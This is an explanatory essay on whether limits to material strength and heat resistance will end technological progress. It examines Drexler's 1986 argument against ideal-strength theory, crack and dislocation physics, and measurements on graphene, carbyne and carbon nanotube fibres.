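# Limits on the strength and heat resistance of materials, and whether they will end technological progress

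## The claim that material limits will end progress

Every solid has a maximum pull it can bear before breaking and a maximum temperature it can withstand before melting or decomposing. Both depend mainly on the energy of the chemical bonds between its atoms. A material property limit is the greatest value of such a property (or the least, where less is better) that any arrangement of matter can have under stated conditions, such as ordinary air pressure. These limits restrict how fast a rotor can spin and how hot an engine can run.

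Material limits also bear on whether technology can keep improving forever. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that in one field after another it cannot. Most of the book is about the enormous powers he expected from assemblers, his name for molecular machines that would build things atom by atom. Chapter 10 is about what even assemblers could not do, and its core is a few pages headed "The Limits to Hardware".

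### The argument

He wrote it as running prose. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it goes roughly like this:

1. Atoms are the only parts from which anyone can build complex, stable hardware.
2. The number of possible arrangements of atoms is finite.
3. So for any clearly defined goal, some arrangement is the best, or ties for best.
4. Strength and heat resistance are simple properties, and the best arrangements for them are probably simple and regular too.
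5. So engineers will get to those arrangements, or very near them, and progress on these properties will then stop permanently.

To support the claim about atoms, Drexler went through the alternatives. Free neutrons decay within minutes, and nearly everything else that comes out of a particle accelerator decays within a few millionths of a second, so none of these would last as machine parts. Engineers can trap light only for a time, and neutrinos not at all. Bare nuclei repel one another so strongly that only the pressure inside a collapsed star packs them together. Drexler allowed that physicists might still find a new stable particle, such as a magnetic monopole (a north or south pole on its own), but thought it would add a possible building material without removing any law of nature. He gave a similar answer to people who expect another revolution in physics. This is a significant concession,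 because a new particle could improve the best possible material even if the laws stayed the same.

The claim that the number of arrangements is finite comes from quantum mechanics. A fixed set of atoms in a fixed volume, with limited energy, has an enormous but finite number of distinguishable states. He compared it to chess, where the pieces and squares limit the possible positions. One of finitely many candidates must rank highest on a given scale, and this part of the argument is close to a theorem.

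The argument that there must be a best possible material has a small gap. A material is a pattern that can repeat at any size, so larger and larger patterns might each be slightly better than the last, with no best one. Improvement would then slow as it approached a limit it never quite reached, which makes little practical difference. The bigger problem is that the argument doesn't show how far away the limit is. It would hold even if the best material were a thousand times better than anything in use today.

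The claim that the limit is close depends on the premise that the best materials are simple. Drexler called strength and heat resistance "brute properties of matter" and held that complex, clever arrangements of atoms could not improve them greatly. If the strongest material is a plain crystal or a straight chain, engineers have few candidates to search. He thought several other goals were simple in the same way, including conducting or blocking heat and electricity, and reflecting or absorbing light. He contrasted these goals with designing computers. The best possible switch may be fairly easy to design, but the best possible computer is vastly more complex, and what counts as best depends on what its owner wants to compute.

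He did not argue for this at any length, and he hedged it: the best arrangements only "seem likely" to be simple. Later physics gives it some support, at least for stiffness. The bulk modulus measures how strongly a material resists squeezing from all sides. As Trachenko (2022), in *Properties of condensed matter from fundamental physical constants*, explains, it is roughly the energy of a bond divided by the volume that the bond occupies:

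$$K \approx \frac{E_b}{a^3}$$

Here $E_b$ is the bonding energy and $a$ the distance between neighbouring atoms. By this formula, a new arrangement of atoms can help only if it has more bonding energy per cubic nanometre, and diamond already has a great deal because its atoms are small and each has four bonding electrons. Brazhkin (2020) considers claims of materials several times stiffer or harder than diamond to be completely unreliable. This evidence supports the premise for stiffness and hardness, but strength is a different property, since window glass is stiff yet breaks easily. A limit on strength therefore needs a separate physical argument.

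The conclusion also depends on someone finding the best arrangement and building it. Drexler expected assemblers to make this possible and automated engineering to speed up the search. He later stated the idea more generally in two one-line laws, published by Edge as *Drexler's Law*: physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law, and a technology that gets close to them must build with atomic precision. He did not expect engineers to reach every optimum exactly. The last small gain may not be worth pursuing, and the next-best arrangements will often be nearly as good.

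He meant the word "permanently" literally. He anticipated the objection that a million years without improvement must be an overstatement, and replied that no rearranging of atoms will move a natural limit. He wrote that limits exist wherever goals are clearly defined, but he saw no end to progress in art or mathematics, where people keep changing the standards.

### Two numbers and the units behind them

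Drexler estimated that the strongest possible materials will be roughly ten times as strong as the strongest steel wire of his day. He also estimated that, at ordinary pressures, the vibrations of heat will tear apart the most refractory solids (those that keep their form and usefulness at very high temperatures) at around 4,000 °C.

Stress is force divided by the area it acts on. For strong materials it is usually measured in gigapascals (GPa), and one gigapascal is a billion newtons per square metre. A 100-kilogram load hanging from a wire with a cross-section of one square millimetre produces a stress of about 1 GPa in the wire. Tensile strength is the greatest pulling stress a material can bear before it breaks. Ordinary structural steel breaks at about 0.5 GPa, so a wire made of it would snap under that load.

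Density is mass per unit of volume: 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre for water, about 7,850 for steel. Dividing tensile strength by density gives specific strength, in newton-metres per kilogram, which decides how well a material can carry its own weight. The easiest way to picture it is as a length. A cable of constant thickness, hanging from its top end, breaks under its own weight when it is longer than

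$$L = \frac{\sigma}{\rho g}$$

where $\sigma$ is the tensile strength, $\rho$ the density and $g$ the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For mild steel $L$ is about 4.7 kilometres. The best piano wire and the fibre Kevlar bear nearly the same stress, 3.3 and 3.6 GPa, yet the wire could hang about 44 kilometres and the Kevlar 256, because Kevlar is so much lighter. Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability* applies the same idea to cars. To make a steel car stronger, its builders must make it heavier. Clever design can shift that trade-off a little, but shifting it a lot takes a different material.

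"Ten times the strength" could mean strength by area or by weight, and in the chapter Drexler specifies neither the basis of comparison nor the wire. If the wire was as strong as the best piano wire, the limit is about 33 GPa by area, or about 4.3 million newton-metres per kilogram by weight. A carbon fibre already on sale reaches 3.9 million newton-metres per kilogram, so the reading by weight would leave almost no room for improvement. The reading by area is surely more charitable to Drexler. He added that the best cable material appeared to be carbyne, a form of carbon whose atoms sit in straight chains.

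The choice of basis also explains why other writers' figures look so different. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, an article on molecular manufacturing, predicts materials more than 50 times stronger than steel of the same weight. Solid carbon has between a quarter and a half of steel's density, so a carbon material ten times as strong as steel by area is about 22 to 37 times as strong by weight. Comparing it with structural steel instead of the best wire makes the multiple about six times larger, so "ten times" and "fifty times" could easily describe the same material.

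The kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature, and its degrees are the same size as Celsius degrees, so adding 273 to a Celsius temperature converts it to kelvin. Water boils at 373 K. The estimate of 4,000 °C is about 4,270 K, which is about 1,500 degrees cooler than the surface of the Sun.

Chemical bonds hold a solid together against both pulling and heat. A bond is an attraction between atoms that comes from the arrangement of their electrons around the nuclei. Its energy is the energy needed to pull the atoms apart, measured in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt, so an AA battery gives each electron about 1.5 eV. Removing the electron from a hydrogen atom takes 13.6 eV, according to the quantum mechanics textbook *From Qubit to Qubit* (2026). Bonds in solids are weaker, and a strong one takes several electronvolts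 to break.

The typical energy of thermal motion is about 0.025 eV at room temperature. At 4,000 °C it is about 0.37 eV, perhaps a tenth of the energy of a strong bond. Solids evidently fail long before the average vibration has enough energy to break a bond by itself.

### Records, ceilings and bounds

People use the word "limit" for at least three different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing them up.

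A record is the best value measured so far, so it is a lower bound on the true limit. In 2000, for instance, experimenters pulled on carbon nanotubes, which are hollow cylinders of carbon a few millionths of a millimetre across or somewhat more, and found one that held 63 GPa. The limit on tensile strength is therefore at least 63 GPa, nearly twice the 33 GPa worked out above. This means the 1986 estimate, on its most natural reading, was too low, at least for microscopic specimens.

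A model-based ceiling is an upper limit derived from a theory, using assumptions that may not hold for a new material or under new conditions. Theorists have put the ceiling for nanotube strength at both 100 GPa and 300 GPa, and this threefold gap gives some idea of how much such estimates depend on their assumptions.

A fundamental bound follows from physical law or the constants of nature and applies to every material. Trachenko gets one for stiffness by putting the most favourable values into the formula for the bulk modulus. He uses hydrogen's 13.6 eV for the bond energy and the Bohr radius, the natural size of a hydrogen atom, for the spacing, which is smaller than the distance between atoms in any real solid. The result is about 14,700 GPa, compared with about 450 GPa for diamond. Most of the difference comes from the spacing. Diamond's atoms sit about three Bohr radii apart, and because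 the modulus varies inversely with the cube of the spacing, this divides the estimate by 27, to about 540 GPa.

For strength there is a bound that does not mention atoms at all. Brown (2012), in *Tensile Strength and the Mining of Black Holes*, starts from an energy condition that all observed matter obeys and shows that the tension in a rope at rest cannot exceed its mass per unit of length times the speed of light squared. Divide both quantities by the rope's cross-section, and this becomes a bound on specific strength:

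$$\frac{\sigma}{\rho} \le c^2 \approx 9 \times 10^{16}\ \text{N·m/kg}$$

He notes that flawless carbon nanotubes reach no more than a hundred-millionth of this limit. The limit is about as secure as anything in physics, but it is too high to help someone designing a bridge. Limits tight enough for an engineer to use depend on a model, so they tend to be less certain.

The two 1986 figures, ten times the strength of steel wire and 4,000 °C, are estimates of what the strongest known bonds could do, so they belong with the model-based ceilings. They are not records, because nobody had made such materials, and they are not fundamental bounds. Drexler was fairly open about this. He wrote that it is easier to be sure that something is possible than that it is not, that knowledge of some limits remains loose, and that "we may misjudge the limits today". His claim of permanence applies to the true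 limits, wherever they lie, and not to these two figures, so a reader can reject both and still accept his argument.

### Quality and quantity

Drexler distinguished these limits on the quality of things from limits on their quantity, which depend on natural law but also on how much matter and energy are within reach. For example, a thicker steel cable can carry a heavier load, but the steel itself is no better. The cable's weight grows in the same proportion as the load it can carry, so it can hang no further than a thin one before breaking.

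He saw a great deal of room for growth in quantity. People then used less than a ten-thousandth of the solar energy that strikes the Earth, and the rest of the solar system offered far more. But nothing spreads faster than light, so the resources within reach can grow at most with the cube of time, and exponential growth eventually exceeds that. He estimated that unchecked population growth would overrun them in one or two thousand years. He also complained that *The Limits to Growth*, a report to the Club of Rome, tried to describe limits on quantity without first asking how good technology could become. He started with the quality of technology, which is sensible because the quality of the available machines determines which resources anyone can use.

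Judging the 1986 claim requires answering three questions: where the limits on strength and heat resistance lie, how certain our knowledge of them is, and what stops when engineers reach them. The last is the easiest to overlook. An engineer who cannot get a stronger cable may still find a design that puts less stress on the existing one. Even a complete halt in the improvement of cables and furnace linings would fall far short of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls technological maturity, a state in which capabilities in general are close to the greatest anyone could feasibly attain.

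## How atomic bonds set a ceiling on strength

A flawless crystal can fail when one layer of atoms slides over the next or when two neighbouring layers separate. Its ideal strength is the stress at which it becomes unstable and its bonds break all at once. Physicists had rough formulas for both kinds of failure by the middle of the twentieth century, long before anyone could check them by computer.

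### Sliding one layer over another

The Soviet physicist Yakov Frenkel worked out the stress needed for sliding in 1926. Picture two layers of atoms stacked like egg trays, with the upper atoms resting in the hollows of the lower layer. Pushing the upper layer sideways makes its atoms climb out of their hollows. The resistance grows, peaks, and drops to zero when they are balanced halfway to the next hollows, after which they fall in by themselves. If the hollows are a distance $b$ apart, the simplest curve that behaves this way is a sine:

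$$\tau = \tau_{max} \sin\frac{2\pi x}{b}$$

Here $\tau$ is the sideways stress and $x$ the distance the layer has moved. For very small movements the curve has to agree with ordinary elasticity, in which the stress is $Gx/h$, where $h$ is the spacing between layers and $G$ is the shear modulus, the material's stiffness against sideways distortion. Matching the two slopes gives

$$\tau_{max} = \frac{Gb}{2\pi h}$$

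Since $b$ and $h$ are usually similar, this is about $G/2\pi$, or 16% of the shear modulus. *Myths about new ultrahard phases* (Brazhkin and Solozhenko, 2018) gives a value of about 85 GPa for diamond.

Later work lowered the estimate for metals, partly by correcting the geometry. In nickel, the easiest slip moves each layer by only about 0.7 of the layer spacing, which reduces the estimate from 16% to 11% of the shear modulus. The layers can also rise slightly as they slide over each other, which makes slip easier. *Insight into Ideal Shear Strength of Ni-based Dilute Alloys using First-Principles Calculations* (Shimanek, Shang and colleagues, 2021) allowed for this and found a strength of 5.1 GPa for pure nickel. A first-principles calculation works out the behaviour of the electrons from quantum mechanics, without fitting it to measured strengths. For tungsten, one of the stiffest metals,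 *The ideal strength of tungsten* gives about 18 GPa, or 11% of the shear modulus.

Shimanek's group then replaced one nickel atom in every twelve with each of 26 other elements in turn. No alloy exceeded about 5.5 GPa, and the four weakest fell below 3.7 GPa. Alloying greatly strengthens everyday metals by obstructing the movement of defects, but a perfect crystal has no defects to obstruct. The results modestly support Drexler's premise that clever arrangements of atoms cannot greatly improve strength, though the test was narrow because every alloy was still mostly nickel.

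Pulling on a rod also shears it. The shear stress is greatest on planes at 45 degrees to the pull, where it equals half the pulling stress, so flawless nickel should start to slip at a pull of roughly 10 GPa. Diamond resists sliding so well that its layers separate first, so for the strongest materials the estimate for pulling matters most.

### Pulling layers apart

The usual formula for this comes from the Hungarian-born physicists Michael Polanyi and Egon Orowan. It assumes, as FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Theoretical Normal Strength* explains, that all the atoms on the breaking plane separate simultaneously. As two layers move apart, the stress between them rises to a peak and then fades to nothing. Orowan again used half of a sine wave for the curve, and two known quantities fix its shape:

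1. At the start, the slope must match the material's ordinary stiffness. If the layers begin a distance $a_0$ apart and move a further distance $x$, the stress is $Ex/a_0$, where $E$ is Young's modulus, the stiffness against pulling.
2. The area under the whole curve is the work done in separating the layers. Separation creates two new surfaces, so this work is $2\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the energy needed to create one square metre of surface.

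If the sine has wavelength $\lambda$, the first condition gives $2\pi\sigma_{max}/\lambda = E/a_0$ and the second gives $\sigma_{max}\lambda/\pi = 2\gamma$. Multiplying them together eliminates $\lambda$:

$$\sigma_{max} = \sqrt{\frac{E\gamma}{a_0}}$$

A strong material therefore needs stiff bonds, a high energy cost for new surface, and closely spaced atoms.

Diamond has all of these. It splits most easily across the planes at right angles to one of its four bond directions. About 18 bonds cross each square nanometre of such a plane, and each takes about 3.7 eV to break, so splitting the crystal there costs about 10.6 joules per square metre, the figure in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*. Half of that, 5.3, is the surface energy. Young's modulus in this direction is 1,207 GPa and the bonds are 0.154 nanometres long, so

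$$\sigma_{max} = \sqrt{\frac{(1.207\times10^{12})(5.3)}{1.54\times10^{-10}}} \approx 2.0\times10^{11}\ \text{Pa}$$

or about 200 GPa.

First-principles calculations give about half as much. In *Theoretical Strength and Cleavage of Diamond*, Telling, Pickard and colleagues (2000) stretched a simulated crystal in small steps, letting it narrow sideways and its atoms settle each time, and recorded the highest stress it reached. The peak was 90 GPa along a bond direction, close to the 92.4 GPa given in *ADAIS* (2018), a paper on automating such calculations. It was much higher in other directions, up to 225 GPa along the edge of the crystal's cubic cell, because stretching diamond that way also bends its bonds, which strongly resist bending. But a large crystal pulled along that edge would still tend to split along its weak planes, so 90 GPa is the safer figure for diamond as a material.

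The simple formula overshoots mostly because it assumes that stress follows a sine wave as the bonds stretch. Half the area under a sine wave's arch lies before the peak, so in Orowan's curve half the work of separation is done by the time the stress is greatest. Real bonds soften early and then keep pulling weakly over a long distance. When Liu and Wang (2020), in *Failure of Griffith Theory on Prediction of Theoretical Strength of Ideal Materials*, simulated diamond pulled along the diagonal of a cube face, the stress peaked at a stretch of 23%, but the bonds did not snap until about 39%. At the peak, no new surface had formed and much of the work remained.

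A curve with a tail shows how much this matters. Suppose the stress is

$$\sigma = \frac{E x}{a_0}\,e^{-x/\ell}$$

with the length $\ell$ chosen so that the total work is again $2\gamma$. The starting slope and the area are the same as Orowan's, but only about a quarter of the work comes before the peak. The greatest stress is then $\sqrt{2}/e$, or 0.52, times Orowan's value. For diamond that is 106 GPa, much closer to the first-principles result.

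Simple formulas can also err in the other direction. In 1921 the English engineer A. A. Griffith proposed a related formula, which Liu and Wang tested on four crystals. For copper pulled along a face diagonal, it gives 29 GPa, compared with 7 GPa from a first-principles calculation. For diamond pulled along the cube edge, it gives 124 GPa, compared with 223 GPa from the calculation. Such formulas help explain what makes a material strong, but they are too crude to serve as upper limits.

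### Measuring a perfect sheet

Testing any of this requires a flawless specimen, which in practice must be very small. Lee, Wei and colleagues (2008), in *Measurement of the Elastic Properties and Intrinsic Strength of Monolayer Graphene*, used graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms in a honeycomb pattern. They etched round wells into a silicon wafer, 1 or 1.5 micrometres across and half a micrometre deep, and laid flakes of graphite on top. Where a flake was one atom thick, it stretched over the wells like a drum skin.

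They tested 23 of these membranes, from two flakes, by pressing the very fine tip of an atomic force microscope into the centre of each until it broke. The microscope measured the force. They used diamond tips because the forces were large enough to break ordinary silicon ones. A tip with a radius of 16.5 nanometres broke the membranes at about 1.8 millionths of a newton, and one of 27.5 nanometres at about 2.9 millionths. The size of the membrane did not affect the breaking force, because nearly all the stress was concentrated under the tip.

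Getting from that force to a strength takes a model. The researchers described the sheet's response to a stretch $\varepsilon$ as

$$\sigma = E\varepsilon + D\varepsilon^2$$

where $D$ is negative because the sheet softens as it stretches. Gentle pushes gave $E = 340$ newtons per metre. The unit is force per metre of edge, since a sheet one atom thick has no obvious cross-section. They then chose $D$ so that a simulated membrane broke at the force they had measured with the smaller tip, which gave −690 newtons per metre. The curve peaks at $-E^2/4D$, or 42 newtons per metre, with an uncertainty of 4. A flawless strip of graphene one metre wide could thus hold up about four kilograms.

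The paper divides this by 0.335 nanometres, the distance between layers in graphite, to compare it with ordinary materials. The result is 125 GPa, but the paper reports the strength as 130 GPa, plus or minus 10, at a stretch of 25%.

This strength is partly inferred, but the inference passed a good test. With $D$ fixed from the smaller tip alone, the model predicted that the larger tip would break the membranes at 2,880 billionths of a newton, and the measured average was 2,890. The breaking forces also varied little between membranes, whereas random flaws would have made them vary widely. Earlier first-principles calculations gave a peak of 118 to 121 GPa, within about one margin of error of the measurement.

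So 130 GPa is technically a record, about twice the 63 GPa of the strongest nanotube in the 2000 experiment. But the highly stressed patch was only tens of nanometres across, and graphite fibres large enough to handle are far weaker.

### A chain of single atoms

Carbyne, the carbon chain that Drexler named as the best cable material, usually has alternating single and triple bonds. In *Carbyne From First Principles*, Liu, Artyukhov and colleagues (2013) calculated that a single stretched chain becomes unstable at 11.7 nanonewtons (billionths of a newton), even without any heat. Heat can break the chain at a lower force. At 9.3 nanonewtons, the energy barrier to breaking falls to 1 eV, and a chain at room temperature would last about a day. The ceiling on strength therefore depends on how long the chain must hold the load, as well as on its bonds.

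Two carbon atoms occupy 0.2565 nanometres of a carbyne chain, so a metre of the chain weighs about 1.56 × 10⁻¹⁶ kilograms. Dividing the breaking force by this gives a specific strength of 6.0 to 7.5 × 10⁷ newton-metres per kilogram, compared with a reported 4.7 to 5.5 × 10⁷ for graphene. By the formula for a hanging cable, a carbyne cable in constant Earth gravity could be more than 6,000 kilometres long before it broke under its own weight.

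Strength by area is harder to define, because it depends on how closely the chains pack. The paper treats a chain as an elastic rod 0.077 nanometres thick, and dividing the breaking force by the rod's cross-section would give over 2,000 GPa. No bundle could be that strong, because neighbouring chains would react long before they got that close. If they packed as closely as the layers in graphite, the strength would be about 96 to 120 GPa, roughly the same as graphene, so carbyne's advantage is its strength by weight.

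It may not be possible to make a cable from carbyne. Chemists had made free chains of up to 44 atoms when Liu and colleagues wrote, and chains that touch tend to bond with each other. The calculated barrier to this reaction is 0.6 eV, which suggests that carbyne packed together at room temperature would survive for days. Physics Today's *New carbon structure is strongest yet, but may not be creatable* (2013) reported that some chemists were more pessimistic and thought two pieces might react explosively on contact. Enclosing each chain in a nanotube would keep it away from its neighbours, but the tube would weigh about ten times as much as the chain, so the cable would be hardly better than one made of nanotubes alone. For now, carbyne's strength is best regarded as a ceiling calculated from models, which a usable material may never reach.

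### Why carbon, and why probably nothing much better

Carbon atoms are small and light, and each has four bonding electrons. According to Brazhkin and Solozhenko, this gives diamond more bonding electrons per cubic nanometre than any other known material. Boron, next to carbon in the periodic table, has only three outer electrons. Nitrogen, on carbon's other side, has five, but two of them normally form a pair that takes no part in bonding. Hydrogen is smaller than carbon but ordinarily forms just one bond, which is not enough to build a network.

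Silicon and germanium, the next elements below carbon in the periodic table, also have four outer electrons and form crystals with the same structure as diamond, but their atoms are larger and their bonds are longer and weaker. *Ideal strength of diamond, Si, and Ge* gives calculated ideal tensile strengths of 95 GPa for diamond, 23 GPa for silicon and 14 GPa for germanium. Since the structure is the same, the difference comes from the element. Heavy metals such as osmium and tungsten have nearly as many bonding electrons per unit of volume as diamond, but those electrons are spread more evenly, so layers of atoms slide past each other more easily.

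Rearranging carbon atoms adds almost nothing to their total bond energy, but it can concentrate the bonding in the direction of the load, which leaves the material weaker in other directions. Separating diamond, graphene or carbyne into individual atoms takes about 7 eV per atom. In diamond, that energy is divided between two bonds per atom, and the bonds point in every direction. Graphene has one and a half bonds per atom, all in a plane. Carbyne has one, along a line, so each bond has an energy of about 7 eV, nearly twice that of a bond in diamond.

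Any much stronger material would have to be a new compound or a new arrangement of known elements, because there are no undiscovered light elements. An element is defined by its number of protons, and chemists have found every one up to 118. The best-known rival to diamond is cubic boron nitride, which has diamond's structure with boron and nitrogen in place of carbon. In Liu and Wang's calculations, its weakest direction fails at 66 GPa, compared with 102 GPa for diamond. Brazhkin and Solozhenko do not rule out a solid that resists squeezing better than diamond, but they put the possible gain at no more than 10 to 20%. This limit on stiffness carries over fairly well to ideal strength, since a flawless crystal tends to fail at a stress of around a tenth of its stiffness (an eighth for graphene). The relationship is loose enough that a gain in strength of some tens of per cent would not be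 very surprising, but a tenfold gain would need bonds of a kind nobody has seen in ordinary matter.

### Drexler's factor of ten

The table compares these values with the best piano wire, which has a strength of 3.3 GPa. Specific strengths are in millions of newton-metres per kilogram. Carbyne's strength per unit area assumes the graphite-like packing described above.

| Material | Strength (GPa) | Multiple of wire | Specific strength | Multiple of wire |
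|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's estimate, by area | 33 | 10 | depends on density | – |
| Diamond, weakest direction (calculated) | 90 | 27 | 26 | 60 |
| Graphene (measured) | 130 | 39 | 55 | 130 |
| Carbyne (calculated) | 96–120 | 29–36 | 60–75 | 140–180 |

Drexler set the limit too low on both measures, by a factor of about three or four for strength by area and more than ten for strength by weight. Choosing a different steel wire for the comparison does not correct the error. For graphene to be only ten times as strong by area, the steel wire of 1986 would have had to withstand 13 GPa, about four times what the best piano wire can.

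Evidence for a higher figure already existed when Drexler wrote. Telling and colleagues cite a 1977 experiment in which diamond withstood a local tension of 60 GPa at the edge of a hard, rounded tip, and a 1981 estimate that diamond's strength in its weakest direction is about 53 GPa. He may have been allowing a margin for heat and imperfections, but the chapter does not mention one, and it refers to the strongest materials possible.

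His reasoning about simple structures has held up better than his number. The strongest candidates are a plain crystal, a flat sheet and a straight chain, all made of one element, and their strengths per unit area are within a factor of 1.5 of each other. Experimenters have already reached the calculated ceiling in graphene, to within measurement error. Specimens a few tens of nanometres across have little strength left to gain, so the main room for improvement is in making larger pieces as strong.

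## Why real materials are weaker than the ceiling

Ordinary solids are roughly ten to a thousand times weaker than flawless ones. A glass rod one millimetre thick breaks at about 0.17 GPa, perhaps a sixtieth of the stress its bonds could withstand, and soft pure metals fall even further short of their limit. Small cracks weaken glass, while metals are weakened by dislocations, which are faults in the stacking of the atoms that let a crystal slip one row at a time.

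### Cracks

Griffith (1920), in *The Phenomena of Rupture and Flow in Solids*, a paper often dated 1921, started from the problem of scratched machine parts. A crack concentrates stress at its tip, where elasticity theory puts it at about

$$\sigma_{tip} \approx 2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{c}{\rho}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the stress on the piece as a whole, $c$ is half the crack's length and $\rho$ is the radius of its tip. In this formula, the crack's effect depends only on its shape, so a scratch a ten-thousandth of an inch deep should weaken a shaft as much as a groove of the same shape a hundred times deeper, but experiments had already shown that it doesn't.

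Griffith solved this by counting energy. A crack of length $2c$ in a stretched plate lets the material around it relax, which releases energy $\pi\sigma^2c^2/E$ per metre of the plate's thickness. Its two new faces cost $4c\gamma$. The energy released grows with the square of the crack's length and the cost only in proportion to it, so short cracks stay put and long ones run. The changeover comes when a slightly longer crack would release exactly as much extra energy as it costs:

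$$\sigma_f = \sqrt{\frac{2E\gamma}{\pi c}}$$

With the stiffness and surface energy used earlier, a crack one micrometre long lowers diamond's breaking stress to about 2.9 GPa, less than that of the best piano wire. The formula gives diamond's calculated ideal strength, 90 GPa, only when the crack is about a nanometre long, so any flaw more than a few atoms across weakens the diamond.

To test the theory, Griffith cracked glass bulbs and tubes, heated them to remove leftover stresses, and burst them with internal pressure. The cracks were 4 to 23 millimetres long. The theory predicts that the breaking stress multiplied by $\sqrt{c}$ is constant, and it was, to within about 5%. His formula also predicted this constant to within about 10%, but that was partly luck, because the formula contained an extra factor that the modern version drops. Without that factor, the prediction is only about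 half of what he measured. Breaking the glass evidently took about three times his estimate of its surface energy.

The measured constant also gives the size of the flaws in ordinary glass. Griffith's uncracked rods broke at 0.17 GPa, the stress at which a crack about 5 micrometres long would break them. Such a crack is about ten thousand times as long as the spacing between molecules, but still too small to notice.

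Thin fibres have no room for large flaws, so they should be stronger. Griffith drew glass fibres by hand from a bead at 1,400 to 1,500 °C, left them for about 40 hours, and then hung weights of water from them. Fibres about 0.1 millimetres thick broke at 0.29 GPa, those 0.013 millimetres thick at 1.3 GPa, and the finest, 0.0033 millimetres thick, at 3.4 GPa. From these results, he extrapolated a strength of 11 GPa for a thread one molecule thick.

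Thinness matters only because it excludes flaws. For a few seconds after drawing, fibres as thick as half a millimetre withstood 1.5 to 6.2 GPa, which Griffith estimated from how tightly he could bend them. Over the next few hours, they weakened to the usual strength for their thickness. He concluded that removing flaws might make engineering materials at least 10 or 20 times stronger.

### Dislocations

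Frenkel's calculation of ideal strength assumed that a whole layer of atoms slides at once, but metals slip far more easily than that. In 1934 Orowan, Polanyi and G. I. Taylor independently proposed the reason. A crystal can contain an extra sheet of atoms that ends partway through it, and the line along the sheet's edge is called a dislocation. The atoms there are already out of place, so a small push makes one row of them switch neighbours, which moves the line over by one atom. When the line has crossed the whole crystal, the upper part has slipped by one atomic spacing, though only one row of atoms moved at a time. People can move a heavy carpet in the same way, by pushing a wrinkle across it.

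The standard estimate of the stress that moves a dislocation, which Rudolf Peierls and Frank Nabarro worked out in the 1940s, is

$$\tau \approx \frac{2G}{1-\nu}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\pi h}{b(1-\nu)}\right)$$

where $G$, $h$ and $b$ have the same meanings as in Frenkel's formula and $\nu$, about one third for most metals, measures how much a material narrows when stretched. If $h$ equals $b$, the result is 0.00024 times $G$, about 650 times less than Frenkel's $G/2\pi$. The exponential makes this very rough, but it explains how a soft metal can be hundreds of times weaker than its bonds would allow.

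Metalworkers cannot easily remove dislocations, because bending or scratching a crystal creates more. Instead, they block the dislocations' movement with foreign atoms, the boundaries between crystal grains, and tangles of other dislocations. Piano wire gets its strength of 3.3 GPa this way. Diamond's bonds have fixed directions and resist atoms switching neighbours, so at room temperature diamond usually cracks before it slips.

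### Why longer pieces are weaker

A chain breaks at its weakest link, and a long fibre is in effect a chain of short ones. The Swedish engineer Waloddi Weibull turned this into a formula in 1939. If a fibre consists of $N$ equal pieces, the chance that it breaks at or below a stress $\sigma$ is

$$F = 1 - \exp\left[-N\left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma_0}\right)^m\right]$$

Here $\sigma_0$ is the typical strength of one piece, and $m$ is large when the pieces are all about equally strong. The typical strength of the whole fibre is then $\sigma_0 N^{-1/m}$.

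Suppose one-centimetre pieces of a fibre typically break at 5 GPa and $m$ is 10. A ten-metre length contains a thousand such pieces, and since $1000^{-1/10}$ is 0.5, it typically breaks at 2.5 GPa. A ten-kilometre length breaks at about 1.25 GPa. If the pieces were more uniform, so that $m$ was 50, ten kilometres would break at about 3.8 GPa. Consistency therefore matters as much as average strength in a long fibre. Griffith used the same principle to prepare his specimens. He broke each six-inch fibre several times until about half an inch remained, which eliminated the weakest places before he measured anything.

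A bundle of fibres has a different problem, which the statistician Henry Daniels analysed in 1945. Take five fibres that break at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 newtons. Together they might seem able to hold 20. But at a total load of 10 newtons each carries 2, and the weakest breaks. The other four can hold 12 newtons before the next one breaks, and the remaining three can also hold no more than 12. The bundle therefore fails at 12 newtons, or 60% of the sum. For a very large bundle, the strength is the greatest value of

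$$\sigma\,[1 - F(\sigma)]$$

where $F$ is now the chance that a single fibre breaks at or below $\sigma$. With $m$ equal to 10, the bundle is about three quarters as strong as its average fibre. Unequal slack makes matters worse, because the tightest fibres take most of the load and break first.

Bundling fibres, however, reduces the effect of length on strength. When one fibre breaks, friction with its neighbours can transfer load back to it a short distance from the break, so a flaw weakens only a short stretch of the bundle instead of putting the whole fibre out of use.

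### From one nanotube to a kilometre of fibre

Carbon nanotubes show all these losses. Their calculated ideal strength is about 120 GPa, but early measurements on single tubes mostly fell between 11 and 66 GPa, according to the 2022 review *Controllable Preparation and Strengthening Strategies towards High-Strength Carbon Nanotube Fibers* by Zhu, Yue and colleagues. Flaws explain much of the shortfall. One missing atom reduces a tube's strength by about 26%, and one misarranged group of carbon rings can reduce it by 50%. Researchers later grew much better tubes, which reached about the ideal strength.

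Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Carbon nanotube bundles with tensile strength over 80 GPa*, stretched carbon nanotubes across a 1.5-millimetre gap and pushed them sideways at the middle until they broke. One tube, 2.1 nanometres wide, withstood 122 GPa. That length of tube contains nearly 400 million atoms, and a single missing atom should have lowered its strength to about 90 GPa, so it was probably flawless.

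Bundles of these tubes were weaker because the tubes did not share the load evenly. In an untreated pair, the stress rose to 92 GPa, then fell to 42 GPa when the tighter tube snapped. The other tube broke once the pair had stretched by about 16%. An untreated bundle of seven reached 70 GPa. The researchers repeatedly tightened and relaxed other bundles to even out the tension, and a treated bundle of seven reached 88 GPa. The bundles were centimetres long, but the tests covered only the 1.5-millimetre span.

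These values are based on the cross-section of the tube walls alone. An engineer would also include the hollow cores and the gaps between tubes, which lowers the strength of the treated bundle of seven to 48 GPa. Physics Today's *Carbon nanotubes share the load* (2018) gives about 43 GPa for the bundles. Fibre makers avoid this ambiguity by measuring strength relative to weight, in newtons per tex. One tex is a gram per kilometre, so 1 N/tex equals a million newton-metres per kilogram. The single tube reached about 54 N/tex and the treated bundle about 39.

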